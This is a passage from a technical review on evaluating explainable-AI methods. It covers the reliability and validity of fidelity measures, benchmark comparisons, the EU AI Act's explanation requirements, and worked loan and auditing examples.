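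Sovrano and colleagues set truth aside, while Ayonrinde and Jaburi value the explanatory virtues as evidence of it. Accuracy on new data is plausibly such evidence, but simplicity is more doubtful. Ayonrinde and Jaburi rank simplicity among the three most important virtues, whereas Carnap put it last. Van Fraassen held that simplicity is a reason to use a theory but not to believe it. His doubt applies especially to neural networks, because training rewards a network for its outputs and need not produce a simple mechanism. If the real mechanism is complicated, the simplest explanation that fits the tests will misdescribe it.

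## Whether the measures agree and measure what they claim

An explanation can score well on simplicity and badly on accuracy without either score being wrong, because these are different properties. Disagreement between measures of the same property is more worrying, as when the three measures of fidelity ranked the same attributions differently in the four-feature example. Researchers have therefore begun to test the measures, using two ideas from psychological testing.

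A measure is *reliable* if it gives consistent results, and *valid* if it measures what it is supposed to measure. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) applies both ideas to heatmaps and notes that a measure can't be valid unless it is reliable. A reliable measure may still be invalid, though. For example, counting the words in the bank's letter to Ben gives the same number every time but doesn't show whether the reasons are true.

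Reliability is easier to test than validity, because a researcher only has to compare scores with one another. Testing validity directly requires knowing the correct explanations of a network's behavior, and for most networks these are unknown.

### Do different images give the same ranking?

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, borrowed a way of checking fidelity measures from psychology. They treated each explanation method as a test given to the network, each image as an examiner who gives every test, and the fidelity measure as the marking scheme. If the measure is reliable, the explanation methods should rank in much the same order from image to image.

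One study trained a single network to classify the small photographs in CIFAR-10 and scored heatmaps for 10,000 of them. The heatmaps came from four attribution methods and from an edge detector, which served as a control. One measure was the deletion test. The other, called *faithfulness*, changes one pixel at a time and correlates the change in the network's output with the pixel's attribution.

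To compare the rankings from different images, they computed Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha is 1 if every image gives the same ranking and about 0 if the rankings are random. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value in the study was 0.48, for the deletion test after 100 deletions. It fell to 0.37 without the edge detector, which the deletion test consistently ranked low. For faithfulness without the edge detector, alpha was below 0.1.

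A method with the best average score may therefore do worse than its rivals on the image somebody needs explained. This may not be a flaw in the measure. Examiners in psychology assess the same person, whereas each image has its own heatmap, and a method may really explain some images better than others. Alpha can't distinguish these real differences from unreliability in the measure.

The two measures also disagreed with each other. Across images, the correlation between faithfulness and the deletion test ranged from 0.00 to 0.34, depending on the explanation method. Tomsett and colleagues conclude that the measures were not capturing the same thing, but they stress that they studied only one network and one task. Sarpong and Commey cite the study for the broader claim that a method ranked highest by one measure is often ranked lowest by another, but results from a single network can't establish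 that.

### How the replacement value changes the winner

The same study shows that results can depend heavily on one setting. Tomsett and colleagues replaced deleted pixels with either the dataset's average colour or random colours. They also ran the deletion test starting with either the most or the least relevant pixels.

| Deleted first | Replacement | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Most relevant pixels | Average colour | Gradient times input comes first |
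| Most relevant pixels | Random colours | SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, comes first |
| Least relevant pixels | Either | The edge detector and a method called deep Taylor decomposition do best, SHAP comes third, and gradient times input comes last |

Gradient times input scored better than SHAP with one replacement and worse with the other. With 10,000 images, the confidence intervals around the average scores were very narrow, so the reversal is unlikely to be due to chance.

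The edge detector's success in the last row is more alarming. Like deep Taylor decomposition, it gives low relevance to large areas of a single colour, and replacing such an area with the average colour removes little that the network needs. But part of the reversal between the two deletion directions may be legitimate, because deleting from the top of a ranking tests correctness and deleting from the bottom tests completeness.

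In the loan model, the choice of replacement value can reverse a ranking even without noise. Suppose one attribution for Ben ranks his low debt first and another ranks his lack of a stable income first. The table shows how far his score moves, in either direction, when each feature is replaced.

| Replacement | Change from replacing income | Change from replacing debt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
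| 0 or 1 at random (average) | 0.2 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0 |

The attribution that puts debt first scores better when the replacement is 0 and worse in the other two cases. Replacing with 0 shows what Ben's one advantage contributes, while replacing with 1 shows what he would gain from the features he lacks. The bank has to decide which of these it wants to know before it can call either ranking wrong.

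### Trivial and destructive disturbances

Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, test measures without an answer key by describing how a good measure should not behave. Its scores should barely change after a trivial disturbance, and they should change a great deal after a destructive one. Their procedure, MetaQuantus, has four steps:

1. Score the explanations for a set of images with the measure under test.
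2. Add noise to the images or to the network's weights. The noise is trivial if the network's answer stays the same and destructive if the answer changes.
3. Generate new explanations and score them again.
4. Compute four numbers between 0 and 1, and average them.

Two of the four numbers come from a statistical test of whether the scores changed. The third is the share of cases in which an explanation method keeps its rank after a trivial disturbance, and the fourth is the share in which a destructive disturbance makes the score worse. The table gives some ImageNet results, with the last two columns averaged over disturbances to the images and to the weights.

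| Measure | Property | Overall | Same rank after a trivial disturbance | Worse score after a destructive one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel-Flipping (a deletion test) | Fidelity | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Faithfulness Correlation | Fidelity | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.51 |
| Weight randomisation | Dependence on the model | 0.70 | 0.96 | 0.63 |
| Max-sensitivity | Stability | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.23 |
| Entropy | Brevity | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.17 |
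| Pointing Game | Overlap with the marked object | 0.54 | 0.92 | 0.11 |

Faithfulness Correlation compares the total attribution of a group of pixels with the change in output when the group is replaced. The ImageNet experiment ranked only three explanation methods, so a random reshuffle would leave a method in its old place a third of the time. Faithfulness Correlation's score of 0.34 is close to that, so noise too weak to change the network's answer made its ranking about as inconsistent as a random one.

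The Pointing Game checks whether the pixel with the highest attribution lies on the object. Its scores hardly changed under destructive disturbances, and Hedström and colleagues suspect that the marked objects were too large. If a horse fills most of the photograph, even a meaningless heatmap will probably peak on the horse.

An overall score well below 1 doesn't necessarily mean that a measure is bad. If a trivial disturbance changes a measure's scores only by chance, the measure gets about 0.5 rather than 1 on the statistical test, because p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 when nothing has really changed.

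The other weakness is the assumption in MetaQuantus that explanations get worse when a destructive disturbance ruins the network with noise. A heatmap can be just as faithful to a ruined network as to a working one. Hedström and colleagues explain the class that the original network predicted, which the ruined network no longer favours, so there may be less to explain. Even so, a valid measure of fidelity could lose points for correctly giving a high score. They acknowledge that a reliable measure isn't necessarily valid.

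### Twenty measures on the same heatmaps

*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) compared measures on a much larger scale. Its benchmark, LATEC, applies 17 explanation methods to photographs, medical scans and three-dimensional shapes, with nine datasets and three networks for each. It then scores the heatmaps with 20 measures, 11 of them for fidelity. The table shows how three of the methods ranked on photographs, from 1 (best) to 17, by six of the fidelity measures.

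| Measure | Occlusion | LRP Attention | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness Correlation | 2 | 16 | 14 |
| Region Perturbation | 3 | 1 | 16 |
| Pixel-Flipping | 16 | 1 | 17 |
| Deletion | 15 | 6 | 17 |
| ROAD | 8 | 1 | 10 |
| Sufficiency | 10 | 17 | 9 |

LRP Attention, which uses the attention weights in transformer networks, ranks best or nearly worst depending on the measure. A researcher who wanted to promote it could choose Pixel-Flipping, Region Perturbation and ROAD, and report that it ranks first on all three.

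Occlusion covers one region of the picture at a time and records the change in the output. Region Perturbation also covers whole regions, so it resembles occlusion and ranks it third. Pixel-Flipping and the deletion test suit occlusion poorly because they change small groups of pixels, and occlusion can't distinguish pixels within a region.

Klein and colleagues tested whether different measures gave a method more similar ranks than chance would. For occlusion and three other methods, they did so in only about 27% of cases, averaged over fidelity, stability and complexity. The measures mostly agreed on three methods that estimate Shapley values, including Expected Gradients. The dataset and network had little effect on how much the measures disagreed.

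They recommend using many measures, ranking the methods by each one, and reporting both the average rank and its spread. This makes it harder to pick a flattering measure. But they also found that measures with similar mechanisms give similar rankings, so a plain average gives extra weight to whichever mechanism has the most published versions.

Agreement between measures doesn't prove that they are valid either. The three measures of complexity ranked the methods for photographs almost identically, yet Klein and colleagues think all three may be misleading. Grad-CAM and similar methods, whose heatmaps highlight a few compact areas, scored as more complex than methods that scatter colour over single pixels. This is because the measures treat every pixel separately, whereas a person can take in a hundred neighbouring pixels at a glance as one patch.

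### Measures tested on known reasons

In *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024) tested validity more directly by replacing the network with a decision tree. A tree reaches its output by checking one pixel after another, so we can see exactly which pixels it used. They trained one tree on 50,000 artificial pictures of circles, squares and crosses on a black background, and another on similar pictures with textured backgrounds. For each of 2,000 test pictures, they took the pixels the tree had checked as the explanation. They then used four measures to score these explanations, which they regard as perfect.

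| Measure | Expected score | Black background | Textured background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness Correlation | 1 | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Faithfulness Estimate (the "faithfulness" of Tomsett and colleagues) | 1 | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| Region Perturbation | 1 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Infidelity | 0 | 5.99 | 86 million |

Their conclusion that current measures of fidelity are too unreliable for real use is too strong, because a correct explanation needn't get the expected score. Region Perturbation, like the deletion test, depends on how far and how quickly the output falls. In the loan model, even the best possible order of removal gave Anna an area of 0.417 under the deletion curve, not 0, though the ranking was correct.

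The explanations may also be imperfect, because they list the right pixels but weight each one by how well it helped to sort the training data, not by its effect on this particular output. Faithfulness Correlation measures how closely attributions match the effects on the output, so a score below 1 could be correct for these weights.

The difference between the backgrounds is better evidence. The explanations were equally true of both trees, yet Faithfulness Correlation fell from 0.79 on the black background to 0.30 on the textured one. Black replacement pixels stand out only against the textured background, and the measure evidently responds to their visibility as well as to fidelity. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues report that all four measures did worse on textured backgrounds, but the average for Region Perturbation rose slightly.

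A fairer version of the test would score the true explanation alongside deliberately false ones. A valid measure could give the true explanation only 0.3, as long as it gave the false ones lower scores. The result might still not hold for neural networks. Tomsett and colleagues tried a test with known true explanations in early experiments, and found that results from very simple models did not indicate what happened with more complex ones.

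Researchers also need a way to score how closely an explanation matches the reference explanation. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026), which builds artificial data with reference explanations, notes that many such scores exist and adopts three from research on where people look in pictures.

### Noise, choices and theories

Measures can disagree because of noise, because researchers calculate the same property in different ways, or because the measures assume different theories of explanation.

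Noise is the easiest of these to detect, because it shrinks as a researcher uses more images or random samples. It may partly explain why infidelity correlates so weakly with other fidelity measures, since many programs estimate infidelity from a small sample of changes to the input (50 in LATEC). In *DocXEval*, monotonicity was as uncorrelated with the other fidelity measures as infidelity was, while sensitivity-n had correlations of about 0.5 to 0.65. If a much larger sample didn't raise infidelity's correlations, noise would be an unlikely cause.

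A researcher can test whether a choice in the calculation is responsible by changing only that choice, as Tomsett and colleagues did with the replacement colours. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) attributes conflicting findings in the field to inconsistent choices of this kind, including replacement values, datasets and the thresholds for masking pixels. Shared software hasn't solved the problem, because two researchers can run the same program with different settings.

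*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) altered 116 internal features of a language model and compared the effects with SHAP's attributions. SHAP had a modest but significant correlation of 0.26 on "importance" faithfulness (how much a feature matters). On "directional" faithfulness (which way the feature pushes the output), the correlation was −0.05, indistinguishable from zero. Altering only the last token (a word or part of a word) instead of all tokens raised the importance score.

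Shanklin and colleagues rewrite measures of fidelity in a common mathematical form to expose the choices behind them. This form separates how a measure assesses each comparison between inputs from how it combines the results. The rewritten measure has to rank every pair of explanations as the original did, so any difference between two measures must come from one of the form's components. ROAR doesn't fit this form because it retrains the model.

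Better testing can settle these disagreements once people state exactly what an explanation claims. If Ben's attribution is a forecast of what would happen if he ran up debts, the bank can run that case and check which measure gives the more accurate attribution a higher score. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026) offers sensible advice for when no claim is stated. Three deletion and insertion measures ranked its two image models differently, and the paper argues that researchers should report such a conflict instead of drawing a single favourable conclusion.

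Disagreements between theories would remain even with perfect measures. Suppose the bank publishes its formula, and someone has to choose between two true explanations of Anna's approval. One lists the contributions of all three features, and the other is the sentence "a stable income was enough". A measure that follows Salmon will score the list higher because it leaves out no cause, while one that follows van Fraassen will score the sentence higher because it answers why the bank approved her rather than refusing her. Testing more applicants or using more computation can't settle the disagreement, because every test needs a standard of success and the two theories have different ones.

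*Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) attributes disagreements between explanation methods to their different mathematical aims rather than to noise. But methods with different aims can share a theory of explanation. Shapley values and the gradient both describe how inputs affect an output, so their disagreement shows only that they measure different aspects of those effects.

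Experiments can still show whether measures from different theories tend to give similar results in practice. It would be most useful to find that fidelity scores predict how well people perform, since researchers could then screen methods by computer before recruiting anyone. There is little evidence that they do. Yeh and colleagues computed infidelity on exactly the parts of the image that people were asked about, and Liedeker and colleagues compared their measures with people's ratings rather than their performance.

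*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) has a more suitable design. For several versions of Shapley values, it computes a deletion score and how concentrated the attributions are on a few features, and examines how analysts behave when they use the explanations in high-stakes work. If the deletion score predicted good decisions, researchers could use it to screen explanations for such work. If it didn't, it might still be a valid measure of fidelity, because analysts can ignore a true explanation, as people did with the ingredient lists in Buçinca and colleagues' study.

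## Choosing measures for a given use

No measure suits every use, because people ask different questions about a model and have different access to it. Ben, who was refused a loan, can learn what he lacks from the explanation "with a stable income, you would have got the loan", but it doesn't help a developer who wants to know how the bank treats debt.

For some systems, lawmakers have already decided who must be able to understand what.

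### Four requirements from the proposed AI Act

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include those that assess people's creditworthiness. Sovrano and colleagues studied the 2021 proposal for the Act to determine what a measure of explainability would have to do. They identified two purposes for explanations, which are to help users interpret a system's output and to help show that the system complies with the law. The technical documentation in which a provider describes the system's general logic serves the second purpose.

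From these purposes they derived four requirements for any measure:

- *Risk-focused*: it captures how well the explanations let people assess risks to the rights and freedoms of those affected.
- *Model-agnostic*: it works for every kind of AI system under the Act.
- *Goal-aware*: it adapts to the needs of different people and to every high-risk application.
- *Intelligible and accessible*: anyone can find out how it works and reproduce its results.

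They then judged the five theories of explanation, and with them the measures that each theory supports:

| Theory | Risk-focused | Model-agnostic | Goal-aware | Intelligible and accessible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal realism | Yes, if understanding risks means understanding causes | Not yet | No, it covers only goals related to causes | Can be |
| Constructive empiricism | Yes, if explaining risks means answering why-questions | Not yet | No, it covers only why-questions | Can be |
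| Ordinary language philosophy | Can be | Maybe, if every explanation can take the form of text | Yes | Can be |
| Cognitive science | Can be | Yes, because people do the judging | Yes | Unlikely, because studies are costly and hard to reproduce |
| Naturalism | Can be | Yes, because people do the judging | Yes | Unlikely, because it usually relies on costly studies |

Every theory meets the risk requirement, so it doesn't help choose between them. The two "not yet" verdicts are hard to defend. Deletion tests and checks that a counterfactual is valid need only the model's outputs for altered inputs, so they work on almost any model. The kind of explanans limits these measures instead, since nobody can count the changed features in a rule list.

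Studies with people are expensive, and their results are hard to reproduce. But regulators approve medicines based on such studies, and researchers can make the results more reproducible by recruiting more participants.

Ordinary language philosophy is the only theory of explanation that avoids a clear failure, but its one measure in the survey, Sovrano and Vitali's own Degree of Explainability, assumes that the text is true.

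The requirements also seem to be written for a single measure that covers every system under the Act. A standard could instead prescribe one measure for heatmaps and another for letters. Sovrano and colleagues come close to this view in their conclusion by suggesting that different measures may complement each other.

### The Act as adopted, and the standards

The final Act has three articles about explanations, each for a different group of people. In the European Commission's text of *Article 13*, consolidated to July 2026, a high-risk system must be transparent enough for the *deployer*, the organisation that uses it, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Under *Article 14*, the people who oversee the system must be able to interpret its output correctly, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, and override it. Under *Article 86*, people significantly affected by a decision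 in a way they consider harmful have a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision.

None of these articles names a measure of explainability. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to state the system's accuracy and the metrics used to assess it, but the provider doesn't have to quantify how well anyone can explain the system. The instructions must also be "concise, complete, correct and clear", with no measures given for these properties. Although "correct" applies to the instructions and not to each explanation, a measure that ignores whether explanations are true still fits the requirement poorly.

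Sovrano and colleagues did not analyse the right to explanation in Article 86 or any similar right. In *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making*, BEUC (2026) writes that it and its member organisations successfully called for this right, and that the explanations must enable consumers to challenge decisions effectively. In an opinion piece, AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, expects the right to have limited practical effect. The EU's data protection law already contains an equivalent right, and Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't provide one.

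Most duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that year, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they now begin on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, gives employment, education and access to essential services as examples of the listed uses. Credit scoring falls under essential services. The starting date of Article 86 is less clear. The Sozialministerium's *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025), an Austrian consumer manual, gives 2 August 2026, but it predates the amendment, and the Commission's timeline has no separate entry for the article.

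Technical standards could supply the measures that the articles lack. Under Article 40, the authorities presume that a system complies if the provider has followed the relevant European standards, so a measure in one of these standards would help determine which systems are presumed to comply. By 2021 the European standards bodies ETSI and CEN-CENELEC had issued only white papers and preliminary documents.

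The international body ISO has come closer to naming measures. According to Sovrano and colleagues, its 2020 technical report on trustworthy AI gives continuity, consistency and selectivity as the key measurements of explanation quality. Continuity and consistency are properties with several measures each, while "selectivity" in the research literature is usually a deletion test. However, a technical report doesn't set requirements. ISO (2025) has since published a specification, ISO/IEC TS 6254, but its stated subject is methods for achieving explainability rather than ways of scoring it.

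### What experts and lay people consider important

If the law doesn't prescribe a measure, a bank or hospital can start from what people need. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, asked 35 XAI experts and 32 lay people to rate the importance of twelve criteria from 1 to 5. Each expert considered up to six uses of one AI application, such as loan evaluation or medical diagnosis. The lay people, recruited online for their investment experience, considered five uses of an investment assistant. The table shows some of the average ratings, with experts first and lay people second.

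| Criterion | Improving a model (experts only) | Supporting a decision | Auditing a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness (fidelity) | 4.61 | 4.14 / 4.31 | 4.54 / 4.78 |
| Completeness | 3.67 | 3.11 / 3.59 | 4.37 / 4.19 |
| Stability | 4.27 | 3.83 / 3.94 | 3.83 / 4.12 |
| Ease of understanding | 3.94 | 3.97 / 4.19 | 3.49 / 3.72 |
| Actionability | 3.48 | 3.91 / 4.03 | 3.06 / 3.66 |
| Brevity | 3.42 | 3.31 / 2.84 | 3.03 / 2.62 |

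Fidelity came first overall in both groups, but the other priorities depended on the use. Experts ranked completeness last of the twelve for supporting a decision and third for auditing. They ranked actionability higher for supporting a decision than for auditing.

Experts and lay people shifted their priorities between uses in much the same way, with no significant difference between the groups (p = 0.529), though a study this small could have missed one. The groups did differ in their overall ratings of the criteria (p = 0.002). Lay people rated suiting an explanation to their own needs and preferences higher than experts did (about 3.9 against 3.1) and brevity lower (2.98 against 3.45).

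Two of the three highest-rated criteria overall have hardly any measures. One is whether an explanation makes its limits clear, which both groups rated 4.25. The other is whether it conveys how certain the model is, which the groups rated 4.15 and 4.26. Liao and colleagues knew of no established way to measure how well an explanation conveys certainty, but they suggest testing whether people can tell from it when a prediction is uncertain. Neither criterion is among the seven properties in the review by Dembinsky and colleagues. Anyone who starts from a catalogue of existing measures would overlook both.

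These ratings are opinions about imagined tasks. Buçinca and colleagues found with the photographs of meals that people's preferences in a simplified task can reverse when they make real decisions. The survey also left out people who want to contest a decision, so it doesn't cover Ben.

### A procedure for choosing

Dembinsky and colleagues offer a practical procedure, although they regard full guidelines as an open research problem:

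1. Identify the kind of explanans, which determines which measures apply. For examples such as counterfactuals, researchers have used 15 of the 41 groups of measures, and another 10 look adaptable.
2. Pick the properties that matter most for the purpose.
3. Check the access that each measure needs. Measures that require special data or a specially chosen model mostly suit researchers who are testing a method, and are of less use to someone with a fixed system.
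4. Read the detailed descriptions of the measures that remain.
5. Use several complementary measures, with more than one reasonable setting for each.
6. Compare the scores with those of a naive or random explanation.

One recommendation, when in doubt, is to prioritize fidelity for trustworthiness and brevity for accessibility, where it is often the most practical concern. Respondents in Liao's survey agreed about fidelity but ranked brevity near the bottom. They may have underestimated how tiring a long explanation is, since they rated ease of understanding much higher. A sensible compromise is to test whether readers understand the explanation and shorten it if they don't.

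Some researchers whom Dembinsky and colleagues cite recommend a step before all of these: training a simple model directly on the data and using it if it performs as well as the complex one. The bank could replace its formula with the income rule and make exactly the same decisions. Nobody would then have to measure how faithfully the rule represents the formula, because the rule would be the model. But the bank would lose the formula's scores, which it might need for setting interest rates.

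### Pass marks and merged scores

Few measures come with a threshold for a good score, but a score should at least beat that of a random explanation. For example, removing Anna's features in the order income, debt, history gave an area of 0.417 under the deletion curve. The average over all six orders is 0.517, so her attribution does better than chance. But two of the six orders give 0.417, because debt and history are interchangeable for her. One applicant is therefore weak evidence, and the bank would have to test many.

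How accurate an explanation must be depends on how much harm an error would do, so beating chance isn't enough by itself. One false reason in a letter is too many if Ben spends a year acting on it. A developer might accept heatmaps that are right four times out of five, because she can check each suspicion by testing the network.

Combining the scores from several measures can hide a false reason in an explanation. Dembinsky and colleagues list proposals for scaling scores and combining them by weighted sums or harmonic means, and find no consensus. One of the two reasons in the bank's letter is true, so the letter gets 0.5 for correctness, and it matches the loan officers' marks perfectly, so it gets 1 for plausibility. A letter that names only Ben's income gets 1 for correctness and 0.5 for plausibility. Both letters have an average of 0.75 and a harmonic mean of 0.67, even though the harmonic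 mean penalises a single low score more heavily. If the bank gives plausibility a weight of 0.6, the letter with the false reason scores 0.8 and the other scores 0.7.

It is safer to set a minimum for the property that matters most, discard every explanation that falls below it, and compare the rest on other properties. If the bank requires a correctness of 1, it discards the letter with the false reason, whatever the weights are.

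### The XAI Evaluation Card

A person choosing a measure also needs to know when it fails. Gipiškis and Kurasova reviewed eleven surveys and concluded that papers often don't state which property a measure targets or under what conditions its results hold. Papers also seldom report how stable a measure is or discuss its disagreements with other measures, and often provide no software. Their card for documenting measures, the XAI Evaluation Card, has twelve fields in four sections. The right-hand column condenses their example for the area under the deletion curve:

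| Section | Field | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Name | Deletion area under the curve |
| Identity | Target properties | Fidelity |
| Identity | Grounding level | Functionally grounded |
| Scope | Evaluation context | Attributions for single images or texts, from a model that outputs probabilities or similar scores |
| Scope | Assumptions | Removing the top features lowers the output if the explanans is faithful; the replacement value is meaningful |
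| Validation | Implementation | Available, with a link |
| Validation | Evidence | Very sensitive to the replacement value; needs many runs of the model per input |
| Validation | Gaming risk | A method could pick features whose removal makes the input look unnatural |
| Validation | Known failures | Correlated features |
| Relationships | Other measures | Resembles comprehensiveness; may disagree with Faithfulness Correlation |
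| Relationships | Disagreements | Takes priority over insertion if the purpose is to find features the model can't do without |
| Relationships | Limitations | May capture how the model copes with missing data instead of fidelity |

The card has no field for stating which scores are good, which is probably the most basic thing a user needs to know. Such a field might have exposed the reversed scale in the example. A field for the score of a random explanation would also help make up for the lack of thresholds.

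The field on disagreements records which property takes priority in the intended use. The inventor of a measure can't foresee every use, so a developer or auditor who adopts the measure should fill in that field again.

Gipiškis and Kurasova want conferences to add the card to their existing reproducibility checklists, starting with specialised workshops. They suggest that language models could draft the factual fields, while each paper's authors write those that need judgement, such as gaming risks and failure cases.

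### A developer looking for a fault

A developer who suspects that her image classifier recognises horses by a copyright tag wants to know which parts of a picture cause the network to answer "horse", so the causal theories of Salmon and Woodward fit her question. Her goal is to improve the model, and the experts in Liao's survey put fidelity and stability first for that use.

She can retrain the network, so she can use measures that need full access. She could train a copy on pictures in which a tag appears on every horse, and confirm that the copy's answers change when she removes the tag. She would then know what the copy relies on, and could reject any heatmap method that misses it. She can also randomise the network's weights and reject methods whose heatmaps stay the same.

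She would test the real network by deleting the region that each remaining heatmap highlights and comparing the effect with that of deleting an equally large region at the centre or at random. She should repeat this with a second replacement colour. Overlap with a hand-drawn outline of the horse would be a poor measure here. If the heatmaps highlight the tag, she can paste it onto pictures of cars. If the network then classifies the cars as horses, she has confirmed the fault without relying on any heatmap.

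These measures show which region of the image matters, but not which feature of that region the network uses. A network that relies on brown fur instead of the animal's shape would still produce a heatmap that highlights the horse, and it would pass every test. Deletion could also miss the tag if the horse alone is enough for the answer, just as it missed Anna's low debt. To detect the tag's influence in that case, the developer would have to delete regions together or intervene inside the network.

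### A bank explaining Ben's refusal

Ben wants to know why the bank refused him rather than approving him, and what he can do about it. Van Fraassen's theory fits the contrast, and Achinstein's covers the practical questions that follow. If the bank is in the EU, Article 86 adds a question about the system's role in the decision, for example whether a loan officer reviewed the score. Measures of attributions and counterfactuals don't test whether the letter describes that role correctly, so someone at the bank has to check that part against the bank's procedure.

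The bank should give each reason in the letter a pass-or-fail test for truth by changing that feature and running the formula again. Ben's payment history fails, so it has to come out of the letter. Some features, such as the guarantor and the savings account, affect the result only when they change together, so the bank has to test them together.

Actionability comes next. The bank can ask applicants which changes they could realistically make, and offer more than one route where the formula allows it. Proximity and sparsity are useful only for choosing between routes that Ben could take.

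Finally, the bank can show the letter to a sample of refused applicants, ask each of them what they would need to be approved, and check their answers against the formula. A control group should get a letter with only general advice about credit, because some people will guess correctly. A satisfaction questionnaire could not replace this test.

These measures would all miss a mistake in the bank's records. If Ben has a stable income but a clerk entered the wrong value, the letter correctly describes how the formula reached its decision but is wrong about his income. He also needs to see the data to challenge the decision in the way BEUC wants. The measures also don't show whether the formula is fair or whether it will still be in use when he applies again.

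### An auditor checking a high-risk system

Suppose an auditor examines a lending network that may use applicants' postcodes. Whether it does is a causal question. Article 14 also requires that loan officers can oversee the network, which depends on whether they can tell when it is likely to be wrong. Holland's theory of mental models fits this second question better. The auditor therefore needs both causal measures and studies with people, although Sovrano and colleagues judge that causal measures aren't goal-aware and that studies with people are unlikely to be accessible.

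Completeness matters more here than in the other two cases. Suppose the provider's explanation names only income, debt and payment history. The auditor can hold these three fixed, vary everything else on the application, and see how much the score changes. She can also submit pairs of realistic applications that differ only in the postcode. The provider may have a reason to hide a fault, so the auditor should choose the applications herself and not reveal them in advance.

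To test the officers' oversight, the auditor needs cases in which the network is wrong. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) quotes the Act's aim that oversight should address risks that remain after a system meets the other requirements, such as those on data and accuracy. The auditor could give officers a set of files that includes some wrong recommendations, give half of the officers explanations, and compare over-reliance and under-reliance in the two groups. The set needs a fair number of errors because small samples give imprecise estimates. If officers accept 7 of 20 wrong recommendations, over-reliance is 35%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 15% to 59%. She can also test whether officers interpret the output correctly by asking them to predict the network's decisions on new applications.

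The auditor could still miss discrimination by proxy. A network that ignores postcodes but uses the branch where people applied would treat both applications in each pair alike. Officers may also work more carefully during an audit than they normally do. Article 14 sets no limit for over-reliance, so if explanations reduced it from 50% to 35%, the auditor could report the improvement but would have no official threshold for judging whether 35% is acceptable.
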